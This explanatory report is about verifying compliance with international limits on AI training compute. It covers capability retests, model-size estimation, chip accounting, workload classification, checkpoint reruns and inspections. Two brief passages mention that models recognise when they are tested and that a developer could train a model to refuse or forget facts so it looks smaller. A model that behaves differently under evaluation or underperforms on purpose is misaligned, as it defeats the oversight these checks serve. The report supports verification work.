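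The tester should also cap the length of answers when thinking is off, because the new model may still write more than the old one, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

Fresh questions take a lot of work to write, and a small set gives an imprecise result. Suppose each model answers a separate set of 100 questions and gets about half of them right. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. On the invented scale with a slope of 0.1, that is 2.8 points, or a factor of 1.9 in implied compute. With 1,000 questions each, the factor falls to about 1.2. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the error further.

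All of these tests require the old model. If the developer has withdrawn it, outsiders have only its published scores, so an agreement that relies on retesting would need to make developers keep earlier versions available.

### What the profile of gains suggests

If a gain remains after the first three changes, its possible causes all affect the trained model: a larger run, a better algorithm, better data, distillation and reinforcement learning. These causes may raise different scores. Reinforcement learning should help most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. A larger pre-training run should help almost everywhere, including in recalling rare facts and predicting unseen text, which reinforcement learning does little to improve.

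Experiments on open models partly support this. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) looked at models given reinforcement-based training on mathematics, code or both. On average, they improved by 11.1% on mathematics and 5.8% on code, and got 0.3% worse on tasks that depend on knowledge.

But reinforcement learning can also improve a broad range of abilities. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model trained on chat without reference answers scored 79.2 on a mathematics test, almost the same as a model trained on mathematics problems (79.8). Training runs that did about equally well on checkable tasks scored from 29.9 to 61.2 on a benchmark of open-ended answers. Better prose alongside better mathematics is therefore not a reliable sign of a larger pre-training run.

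Results from leading models are also mixed. In the April 2026 study that found acceleration on three of four measures, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and tested how well each curve predicted later models' results. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For the fourth measure, the machine-learning puzzles of WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

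Epoch AI's 2025 study of reasoning models found a similar contrast. These models scored far above the earlier trend on competition mathematics, but hardly better on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photo was taken, or on a creative-writing benchmark.

Both studies fit the expected profile of reinforcement learning, but they only weakly support inferring a jump's cause from its profile. Reinforcement learning, inference compute and reasoning tokens all increased within the same few months, so the April study can't separate their effects. WeirdML's answers are also easy to check, since the benchmark measures how accurately the model's code classifies data. Epoch AI suggests that progress on WeirdML stayed steady because developers hadn't trained models for its restrictive setup. If so, the profile shows what developers chose to work on more than which method they used.

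Some open-ended tasks are exceptions too. On AidanBench, which tests creative answers, o1 and several other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 was known for good writing and probably took more training compute. Epoch AI concluded that it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on a given benchmark.

The profile is even harder to interpret because a lopsided rise may only mean that a developer worked harder on one subject. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI in September 2026, but three points behind on a version of the index limited to software engineering.

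### Rare facts and unseen text

Recall of rare facts is a more promising sign because software progress seems to affect it much less. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to store the founding year of an obscure museum. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that a tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of training text that a model had memorised.

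Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and later excluded 89 faulty questions. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Among open models of the same size, accuracy rose by only about 0.1 points a month between 2023 and 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPQA scores rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found serious problems in the first version of Li's paper, but this result held up in every variation tested.

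In the running example, a developer that secretly used ten times the compute would, under the Chinchilla rule, train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters on 3.2 times as many tokens. As a rough prediction from Li's figures, the model's accuracy on rare facts should rise by about 8 points. A better algorithm that left the number of parameters unchanged should barely change that accuracy.

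However, a model may store a fact without being able to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95% to 98% of the facts when given the original passage up to the missing word. Without a thinking step, they could not reliably answer ordinary questions on 25% to 33% of the facts. Better post-training could therefore improve recall without a larger model.

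*Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that thinking can also improve recall, even for simple questions that need no intermediate steps. A tester should therefore measure recall with thinking off. In Li's comparison of 30 pairs, thinking added only 2.3 points on average, but the effect ranged from an 11-point loss to a 17-point gain.

Recall of the most obscure facts seems harder to improve by post-training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on trivia questions. Its exact-match accuracy rose by 27.1% on the trivia test but only 1.5% on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. Li's two hardest tiers also leave room for improvement, since even the best models answer only about a quarter of the hardest questions. Those tiers would be the better test, unless the developer had simply added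 more text about the same subjects.

Loss on unseen text measures pre-training more directly. The tester takes text written after both models finished training and compares how much probability each model gives to the words that follow. A better scaffold or longer thinking doesn't affect the result. The comparison works best before post-training, which changes how a model continues ordinary text. Loss should be measured per character because models divide text into tokens differently. Most closed services don't provide the probabilities, so the tester needs the developer's help or the weights. Even then, the tester can't tell from a lower loss whether the developer used more compute, better data or a better algorithm.

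### Estimating a model's size from outside

A large model costs more to run than a small one, so a model's price and speed give some indication of its size. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) compares GPT-4o with GPT-4, which Erdil took to have 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and $60 for GPT-4, and served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, based on a model of what such systems cost to run on Nvidia's H200 chips. He thought this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

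Price alone gives a much looser estimate of a model's size, because outsiders don't know a closed developer's profit margin. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculates the largest model that a company could sell at a given price without losing money. For GPT-4o, the maximum was 2 trillion parameters, ten times Erdil's estimate. Prices of open models are more informative because, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues, companies that run the same model have to compete with one another.

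Testers can also estimate a model's size from how well it remembers well-known texts, because larger models remember them better. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models short fragments of 37 such texts, including *Hamlet* and the Bible, and asked for the next word. For 19 dense models of known size, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. A test of which of two models was larger did not always give an answer, but about 90% of the answers it gave were correct.

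The method does worse on mixture-of-experts models, for which it can only give a minimum size. The minimum was correct for all 16 such models that Nikolić tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For one model with a trillion parameters, the minimum was 111 billion. Nikolić also had to exclude Gemini Pro and OpenAI's o-series because users can't switch off their thinking.

Li's estimates of model size from rare facts are typically off by a factor of about 1.5 for open models, but the 90% interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which is as large as the size difference expected from the secret run in the example. Comparing two models by the same developer might be more precise, because they probably share much of their data, but only if both are equally willing to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of questions in one hard tier, compared with 15% for Claude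 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 21.5 points lower overall. Taken literally, that gap in scores would mean the newer model is more than 20 times smaller.

The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The code also set negative scores to zero, which made small models look better and inflated the estimates for large ones. After correcting both problems, they estimated about 1.5 trillion, but they didn't trust that figure either. Li agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper estimates about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

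These tests are also less reliable if the developer tries to defeat them. A developer could make a large model look small by training it to refuse obscure questions or to forget famous books. Poor recall is therefore weak evidence that a suspected developer complied. Unexpectedly good recall is harder to fake without storing the facts, so it is a better reason to ask about the model's size.

### Why size doesn't give training compute

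Training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. The declared model in the running example could have 100 billion parameters and be trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training a model of the same size on 100 trillion tokens would take ten times the compute, 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Erdil gives Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B as a real example. They have the same number of parameters, but Meta trained the newer one on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion.

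Training compute is also harder to estimate from recall for mixture-of-experts models. Li finds that such a model's total parameters predict its recall better than its active parameters do, but training compute depends on the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, so someone who correctly estimated its total size but assumed it was dense would overestimate its training compute 18-fold.

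For some closed models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores without using model size, much as the suspicious observer does. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* uses this method to estimate that Claude 3 Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and labels the estimate low-precision. Epoch AI's *Estimation* recommends fitting the curve to models with similar algorithmic efficiency and considering the developer's computing resources. Its confidence labels allow for errors of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. With a tenfold error, the example's 6 × 10^25 FLOP could be anything from 6 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^26, a range that includes both compliance and a very large breach.

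### What the weights add

Someone with the weights can count the total and active parameters exactly, measure the loss on any text, and be sure which model they are testing. Li cites a study in which 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights.

The weights may also contain a trace of how many tokens the developer used. Companies often round a model's parameters to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, and this rounding slightly increases the loss. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) measured the increase in more than 1,500 rounded versions of models at different stages of training. It found that

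extra loss ∝ D^0.53 / N^0.23

for a fixed number of bits, where D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many tokens would make the extra loss about 3.4 times as large. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) also found that the damage from rounding grows with the amount of training data.

In principle, the rounding test could reveal that a model had trained on 100 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, but using it to detect a breach is still conjecture. The formula comes mainly from models with at most 12 billion parameters and about 200 billion training tokens, and other training choices affect the result. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that training on longer texts reduced the damage from rounding in one model, while another late stage of training greatly increased it. Averaging the weights from two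 stages produced a model with less damage than either.

Tests of whether one model descends from another are better established. Training starts from random parameters, and later training leaves traces of that starting point. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 open models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including one model that had trained on 750 billion further tokens. If a developer says that its new model is the old one with more reinforcement learning, this test can check whether the two share a starting point. If they don't, there was another pre-training run to account for. Even if they do, the developer could have used a great deal of compute on further training.

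Some ancestry tests work without the suspected model's weights:

- *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether a model agrees with its supposed parent more often than unrelated models do.
- *Stemma* (2026) needs the token probabilities of the original model but only text from the suspected descendant, and assumes that nobody has altered the descendant to evade the test.
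- *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data, because later examples leave stronger traces. It could help show that a model came from a declared run, but not that the developer did no other training.

Li compares two models' mistakes on questions about rare facts. Models that share weights gave the same wrong answer to roughly 30% to 55% of the questions they both got wrong, while unrelated models almost never did. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as several other companies' models on 36% to 50% of such questions, which Li thinks is consistent with distillation from a mixture of them. Many comparisons rest on a few dozen questions or fewer, so they can suggest distillation but not prove it. The method also requires access to the suspected teacher, so it can't test for distillation from a large model that the developer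 has hidden.

### Signs of each cause

The table compares the expected signs. "Tested" means that the sign has appeared in experiments or comparisons of models, though not in a dispute over a compute limit.

| Cause | Does the rise survive a fair retest? | Other signs | Tested or conjecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pre-training run | Yes | Broad gains, lower loss on unseen text, better recall of rare facts if the model is larger | Link between size and recall tested; detecting a secret run is conjecture |
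| Better pre-training algorithm | Yes | Broad gains and lower loss, with little change in recall at a fixed size | Flat recall tested across open models; using it to judge one developer is conjecture |
| Better data | Yes | Larger gains in subjects close to the new data | Uneven gains tested; effect on rare facts is conjecture |
| Distillation | Yes | Weaker recall than the teacher, with some of the same rare mistakes | Partly tested; identifying a particular teacher from mistakes is conjecture |
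| Reinforcement learning | Partly; much of it may go when thinking is off | Largest gains in mathematics and code, little change in rare facts | Tested, with exceptions |
| Longer thinking | Mostly no, at equal token budgets | More tokens for the same task | Tested |
| Better scaffold | No, if both models use the same suitable scaffold | Gains mainly on long tasks with tools | Tested |
| Test artefact | No, on fresh and correct questions | Gains limited to the affected tests | Tested |

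These signs are more useful for ruling out scaffolds, longer thinking and faulty tests than for detecting a breach, because a new pre-training algorithm can produce the same signs as a larger run. In the running example, a developer could train on ten times as many tokens with its old software, or improve its algorithm tenfold and keep the run at 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Both models could have 100 billion parameters, and both would keep their lead in the retest, improve in most subjects and predict unseen text better.

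Testing recall of rare facts may not distinguish the two models either. The longer run could improve recall by showing the model each fact more often, but Li's figures concern model size and can't be used to estimate that improvement. An innocent developer could also improve recall by adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model without raising its active parameters. That model would then look larger than the one from the secret run, although training it took a tenth of the compute.

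## What records, chips and inspectors can show

Tests can't distinguish a longer training run from a better algorithm, but a run ten times longer uses ten times as many chip-hours. Evidence about chips and their use therefore bears directly on training compute, C. An inspector who can put a ceiling on C doesn't need to know how good the developer's software is.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives capability tests only a modest role, because researchers can't yet predict well how compute, data and algorithms affect what a model can do, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In Scher's view, an unexplained gain can only "indicate a need for further investigation".

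### How much training the chips could have done

The most training that a set of chips can do in a given time is

C_max = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put utilisation at around 50% in many training runs. That is more than the 15% to 35% Epoch AI usually assumes, and an inspector who wants a ceiling should use the higher figure. The table does so for three invented developers with H100 chips, each of which had at most 90 days to train its new model.

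| Declared chips | Most training in 90 days (FLOP) | Room for a run of 6 × 10^25? | Room for any run above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 5,000 | 1.9 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 7.7 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

As in the running example, each new model's scores imply 6 × 10^25 FLOP on the old curve. The developer with 2,000 chips can't have done a run of that size on them, or any run above the limit. If its scores hold up in a fair retest, its software must have become at least 7.8 times as efficient, perhaps with help from someone else's teacher model, even if such a gain seemed unlikely beforehand. For the developer with 5,000 chips, the calculation rules out the large secret run but not a smaller one that still exceeds the limit. For the developer with 20,000 chips, it rules out neither.

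The ceiling also depends on the number format the chips used. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that used 8-bit numbers throughout could have done twice as much training as the table shows. The 2,000 chips could then have reached 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the inspector would need evidence of the format to rule out a small breach. The ceiling also rises in proportion to the length of the training period, and an inspector can't tell from a release date when training began.

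### Counting the chips

The calculation covers only the chips an inspector knows about. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry in which data-centre operators record which chips they own and where they keep them. Inspectors would count the chips, check their identifiers and install cameras to confirm that nobody adds or removes any. Scher and Thiergart think a registry and physical counts are highly feasible within a year. Checking locations remotely, by timing a chip's responses to servers in known places, would take two to four years to develop.

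Work on export controls may provide some of this sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce in about a year to verify where exported chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. It suggests that the same checks could help monitor an international agreement.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has identified the facilities that house only 15% of them. Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large facilities, so inspectors with access to declarations should do better. New chips are easier to track than old ones, because TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make the memory they need. A chip registry would still be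 incomplete, and a count can clear a developer only for the chips in the registry. The registry would also have to exist before the capability jump, because a count made afterwards doesn't establish what the developer had six months earlier.

### Accounting for the chips' time

If a developer has enough chips for a breach, inspectors have to ask what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In its simplest version, the inspector adds up the chip-hours available and subtracts those that verified work explains:

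chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

The developer with 20,000 chips had 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 50% utilisation, its declared run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP accounts for 3.4 million of them, and the developer would have to show that the rest went to other work, such as experiments and serving customers. Training the same model with another 4 × 10^24 FLOP would bring it up to the limit and take only 2.2 million chip-hours, so the developer must explain about 95% of its total to rule this out.

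For a company with 500,000 chips, roughly what Josh You estimated for OpenAI at the start of 2025, the figure is 99.8%. No existing method is likely to be that precise. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a small share of a large total can fall within the margin of error, especially when inspectors rely on outside measurements such as power use. Compute accounting is therefore most useful when the limit is high compared with the largest training run the company could do on all its chips.

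An honest developer can also fail this test. If the declared run averaged only 25% of peak speed, it took 6.7 million chip-hours, but the formula accounts for 3.4 million. The unexplained half would be more than enough for a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest using the utilisation that similar runs achieve and, if necessary, helping inefficient developers to reach it. The problem is worse outside ordinary training, since utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the code.

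### Telling training from other work

Physical measurements could explain some of these hours while revealing less than a developer's own records would. Chips draw power in different patterns when they train a model and when they run one, and workload classification uses this difference to tell which they are doing. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces from a single H200 chip, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. Gargiulo then tested four ways of disguising training as inference, and a strengthened detector still caught training at least 99% of the time for three of them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) used similar measurements,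 also from an H200, to check whether a chip is doing the work its owner declared.

In a dispute, results like these could support a developer's claim that a particular building was serving customers in the months when a secret run would have needed its chips. They wouldn't show the size of a training run or which model it produced. Much of reinforcement learning is also sampling, a form of inference. Baker and colleagues consider classification too coarse to verify most rules by itself. Small error rates matter, since 3% of the 500,000-chip company's computing time is 32 million chip-hours, almost enough for the run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Repeated readings of the same job should reduce the error, unless the classifier consistently misreads that job.

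Scher and Thiergart expect classification to be more reliable if an inspector first reads the code of an approved workload and records its power pattern. Later measurements only have to match that pattern, and the inspector needs to see the code again only when the work changes. They think this method could be ready within two years.

Another proposal is to restrict the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. If the restrictions were in place before the jump, an inspector could leave those chips out of the calculation. Existing networking equipment could enforce the restrictions within a year. However, they might hinder permitted work with images or video, and better methods of distributed training could make them less effective.

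### Repeating parts of the declared run

The most direct evidence about a particular model is a training record that inspectors can test. During the run, the developer saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, along with the data, code, settings and random seeds. An inspector picks some intervals at random, reruns the training for each from its starting checkpoint on secure chips, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. If they match, the inspector has good reason to trust the declared parameter and token counts and can use them to calculate the training compute, C. Outsiders had no such record to check the declared token count for DeepSeek-V3.

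Inspectors can detect widespread false records by checking a small random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When 10% of the records are false, 30 checks find one with 96% probability. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 3,200 checks for the same probability when only 0.1% are false. A breach that multiplied the training compute several times would normally require many false records, so a modest sample could be enough to detect it.

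Cankaya and colleagues also designed a device that records short digital fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor could later ask for the original data and use the fingerprints to check that nobody had altered it. They haven't built the device, but estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

Scher and Thiergart rate partial rerunning as moderately feasible and say it needs one to five more years of development. The same code can give slightly different results on different chips because of rounding, so inspectors would have to decide how close a match must be. Baker and colleagues say researchers have done only limited experiments on how well these checks resist deliberate forgery.

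A prototype from September 2026 suggests that the overhead could be low. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) trained language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters while their system recorded a fingerprint of the parameters and data at every step. Each record is linked to the one before it, so altering a record later would break the chain. The system also repeated 1% of the steps as a check. In the main tests, training took at most 19% longer than usual, and the verifier didn't learn the training method. But a model with 100 billion parameters would be 50 times the size of the largest one they tested. Their practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the program that keeps the record.

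Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace some of this checking. They let a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, but this helps only if the statement is relevant to what is being checked. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from less demanding proofs that a finished model reaches a claimed result on inputs the auditor chose. The second kind checks only the finished model, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of training steps, and it can't establish how many there were. The proof in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) appears to be of this kind. It could confirm a model's loss on unseen text without exposing the weights, which would help with the tests described earlier but not with measuring C. Proofs of every step would be relevant to the limit, but *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof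 systems as computationally demanding and difficult to use for large models.

Evidence of a secret teacher model trained elsewhere would still have to come from the chip accounts or from people.

### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Some methods need no new technology. An inspector who can read the code running on a chip doesn't need a classifier to guess what the chip is doing, and Scher and Thiergart emphasise that greater access can often make up for immature technology. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement provides for continuous on-site monitoring of declared chips. It requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors can't get enough assurance about how they are used. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include rerunning declared work.

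Other fields have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff and see facility records, and lets member states request short-notice inspections that the host can't refuse. Scher notes that no state has yet requested one.

After a jump in capability, inspectors could ask for meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs from the months in question and check whether they all describe the same training run. They could then ask an engineer how long the run took, how many chips it used and whether any training data came from another internal model. Many people would know at least some of the answers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models.

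Whistleblowers can report things that no inspector thought to ask about. Baker and colleagues suggest a developer should regularly send many employees to the inspectors' office, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informant. Governments could also offer rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

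A credible witness could establish that a second run took place, though probably not how many FLOP it used. Silence is harder to interpret, because it depends on how many people would have known about the run and how safe they felt to speak. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start almost immediately, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work, and expect them to become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people know what a company is training.

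### Demonstrating a claimed innovation

An accused developer that attributes the jump to a better algorithm can produce evidence itself by training small models with and without the algorithm while inspectors watch. The inspectors then estimate the algorithm's compute-equivalent gain. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 56,000 H100 chip-hours, or about 28 hours on 2,000 chips.

Suppose the new algorithm has a compute-equivalent gain of 2x in runs of 10^21 FLOP, 2.8x at 10^22 and 4x at 10^23. The gain must be at least 6x to explain the jump if the developer stayed under the limit, and all three tests fall short of that. But the gain grows by a factor of 1.4 with each tenfold increase in compute. If that continues, it reaches about 7.4x at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the size of the declared run. A small rerun can therefore make an honest developer look guilty when the improvement grows with scale.

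Extrapolation can also make a guilty developer look honest. If the growth slowed to a factor of 1.2 per tenfold increase above 10^23 FLOP, the gain at full size would be only 5.5x. The jump would then imply a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the limit. Scher cites practitioners' reports that many ideas that work well in small experiments do poorly in larger ones. Inspectors should therefore ask for runs of several sizes and treat the result as a range.

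A full-size demonstration of the whole gain isn't possible under the agreement, because training with the old software until it matched the new model would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP. But the developer's previous model already shows what the old software achieves with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If inspectors can confirm that the new model used no more compute than that, the difference between the two models in a fair test measures the gain at full scale without extrapolation.

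Confirming the size of the run is more valuable than confirming the method, because the developer could have used the method and still broken the limit.

Inspectors can get evidence on both points by repeating part of the real run. Repeating 1% of the declared training would take about 34,000 chip-hours, or just under three days on 500 chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest replacing one component and checking for the expected effect. For example, if the developer credits a new optimiser, training should go worse when inspectors continue from the same checkpoint with the old optimiser. Replacing a component works less well for benefits that build up slowly over a whole run, and it doesn't work for a new architecture, because the old architecture can't use the new model's checkpoints.

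### Proving innocence without giving away the method

Any of these demonstrations could reveal the innovation to rivals, who could then use it under the same limit without paying for the research. Algorithms are harder to protect than weights. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a guard can notice someone copying it. A description of a new training method may fit on a page, and Baker and colleagues warn that even a report of a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm.

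| Remedy | Who learns the method? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral inspectors | A few people from a third party | Inspectors can't forget what they have seen |
| Restricted report | The inspectors, but not the rival | The rival can't check their reasoning |
| Secure computing | Ideally nobody outside the developer | The technology is immature, and the checks may not fit a new method |

Neutral inspectors have less reason to steal an algorithm than a rival's officials would. But a new international body takes time to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major state. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

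Inspectors can report as little as a "yes" or "no" on compliance. This protects the developer well, but the accusing government has to trust inspectors whose evidence it can't see. Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment caused a milder version of this problem. A government that believes its rival has gained a dangerous lead may not accept a one-word answer.

Secure computing would let software examine the secret material. One version is a trusted cluster, a small data centre where the inspectors provide and operate the chips while the developer controls what information leaves it. Another version, Confidential Computing, relies on security features inside the chips. Both sides approve a program in advance, and the hardware is supposed to run only that program and release only its result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations this way with Anthropic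 and the nonprofit OpenMined.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would withstand a determined state. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related features. Trusted clusters avoid some of these weaknesses, but someone would have to build them. With either approach, a program written before the dispute might not be able to assess an algorithm nobody had seen before. Human auditors could adapt their questions, and the developer could keep those who volunteered physically isolated while they worked. AI auditors could also adapt, and their operators could erase their memory afterwards, but both sides would have to trust the AI auditors to do the job well.

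A developer gives away less if inspectors begin with the checks that reveal least. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious activity more closely, and demand more intrusive access only if doubts remain. For the developer with 2,000 chips, a verified chip count and evidence of the number format would be enough to resolve doubts about those chips, and inspectors would not need to see the algorithm. The developer with 20,000 chips would probably have to let inspectors test its training records. A company with 500,000 chips might reveal much more and still be unable to account for the last fraction of a percent.

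## Deciding whether a jump shows a breach

An accusing government may have to decide whether a jump shows a breach before inspectors have finished, or after they have failed to account for every chip. Besides the jump, it may have a few test results and its earlier opinion of the developer. It can combine these using Bayes' rule, and under plausible assumptions the jump is weaker evidence than it looks.

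### What a jump does to the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of developers break the compute limit and 80% of these violators show a jump. Suppose also that 20% of compliant developers show a jump because of better software or changed tests. Of 1,000 developers, 40 of the 50 violators and 190 of the 950 compliant developers would then show a jump. Only 40 of the 230 developers with a jump, or about 17%, would be violators. This figure is easily confused with the 80%, but it is much lower because compliant developers are so much more common.

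The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of the evidence if there was a breach, divided by its probability if there was none. For the jump it is 80% / 20%, or 4. The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The jump changes them to 4 to 19, which is again 17%.

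Now suppose testers rerun the old and new models with the same scaffold and token budget, and most of the rise disappears. If this result is 30% as likely under a breach as under compliance, the odds of a breach fall to 1.2 to 19, or about 6%, which is close to the observer's starting estimate.

The 5% starting estimate is the hardest number to defend, because no ceiling on training compute has ever been in force and so there is no record of how often parties break one. A government that started at 20% instead would reach 50% after the jump and 23% after the retest. Two governments can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about how likely it is that the developer cheated.

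### Fast and erratic software progress

The likelihood ratio of 4 depends on how often compliant developers show a jump, which in turn depends on how software improves. In the running example, the developer complied only if its software became at least six times as efficient between the two models. The table assumes these efficiency gains follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A spread of 2x means about two-thirds of developers' gains lie between half and twice the typical gain. The 5% starting point and the 80% stay the same.

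| Typical software gain between models | Spread | Chance of a sixfold gain | Likelihood ratio of the jump | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.4x | 2% | 41 | 68% |
| 3x | 2x | 16% | 5 | 21% |
| 3x | 3x | 26% | 3 | 14% |
| 5x | 3x | 43% | 1.8 | 9% |

If software improved slowly and steadily, a jump would be good evidence of a breach. With fast, erratic progress it hardly changes the odds.

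Estimates of software progress, such as the 3.5x a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), vary so widely that nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. An observer who considers all four rows equally plausible would put the chance of an innocent sixfold gain at 22%, the average of the four, and the probability of a breach at about 16%. An accuser could use the first row to make a strong case only after ruling out the other three.

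### Evidence with a common cause

After a jump on one capability index, similar rises on two others add little evidence of a breach, because whatever improved the model, whether a larger run or a better algorithm, probably raised all three scores. Once an observer knows about the first rise, the other two are about equally likely with or without a breach, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1 and the probability of a breach stays near 17%. If the observer instead gave each rise a likelihood ratio of 4 and multiplied all three, the odds would wrongly become 64 to 19, a probability of 77%.

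Evidence adds more when it comes from a different source. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* points to the price of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The model cost about five times as much, which suggests that it was about five times as large. But price isn't fully independent of the scores, since a company can charge more for a better model. Chip purchases, electricity use and engineers' testimony depend on the training run itself, so they can add much more to the evidence from the scores.

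Todd also lists explanations for that jump that need no unusual growth in training compute. Besides catching up and AI-assisted research, both discussed above, he suggests that the model may have learnt general skills that help with many agentic tasks. Each explanation makes an innocent jump more likely and so lowers the likelihood ratio.

### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over a limit on nuclear tests, when each could measure the other's tests only from a distance. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States didn't ratify it until 1990, but from 1976 both countries said they were observing it.

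American analysts estimated the yields of Soviet tests from seismic waves. They averaged readings from many stations to get a magnitude, M, and converted it into a yield with a formula of this form, which van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe:

M = A + B × log10(q) + bias correction

Here q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants fitted to explosions of known yield, which were mainly American tests in Nevada. The equation relating scores to compute has the same form, because S = a + b × log10(g × C) can also be written as

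S = a + b × log10(C) + b × log10(g)

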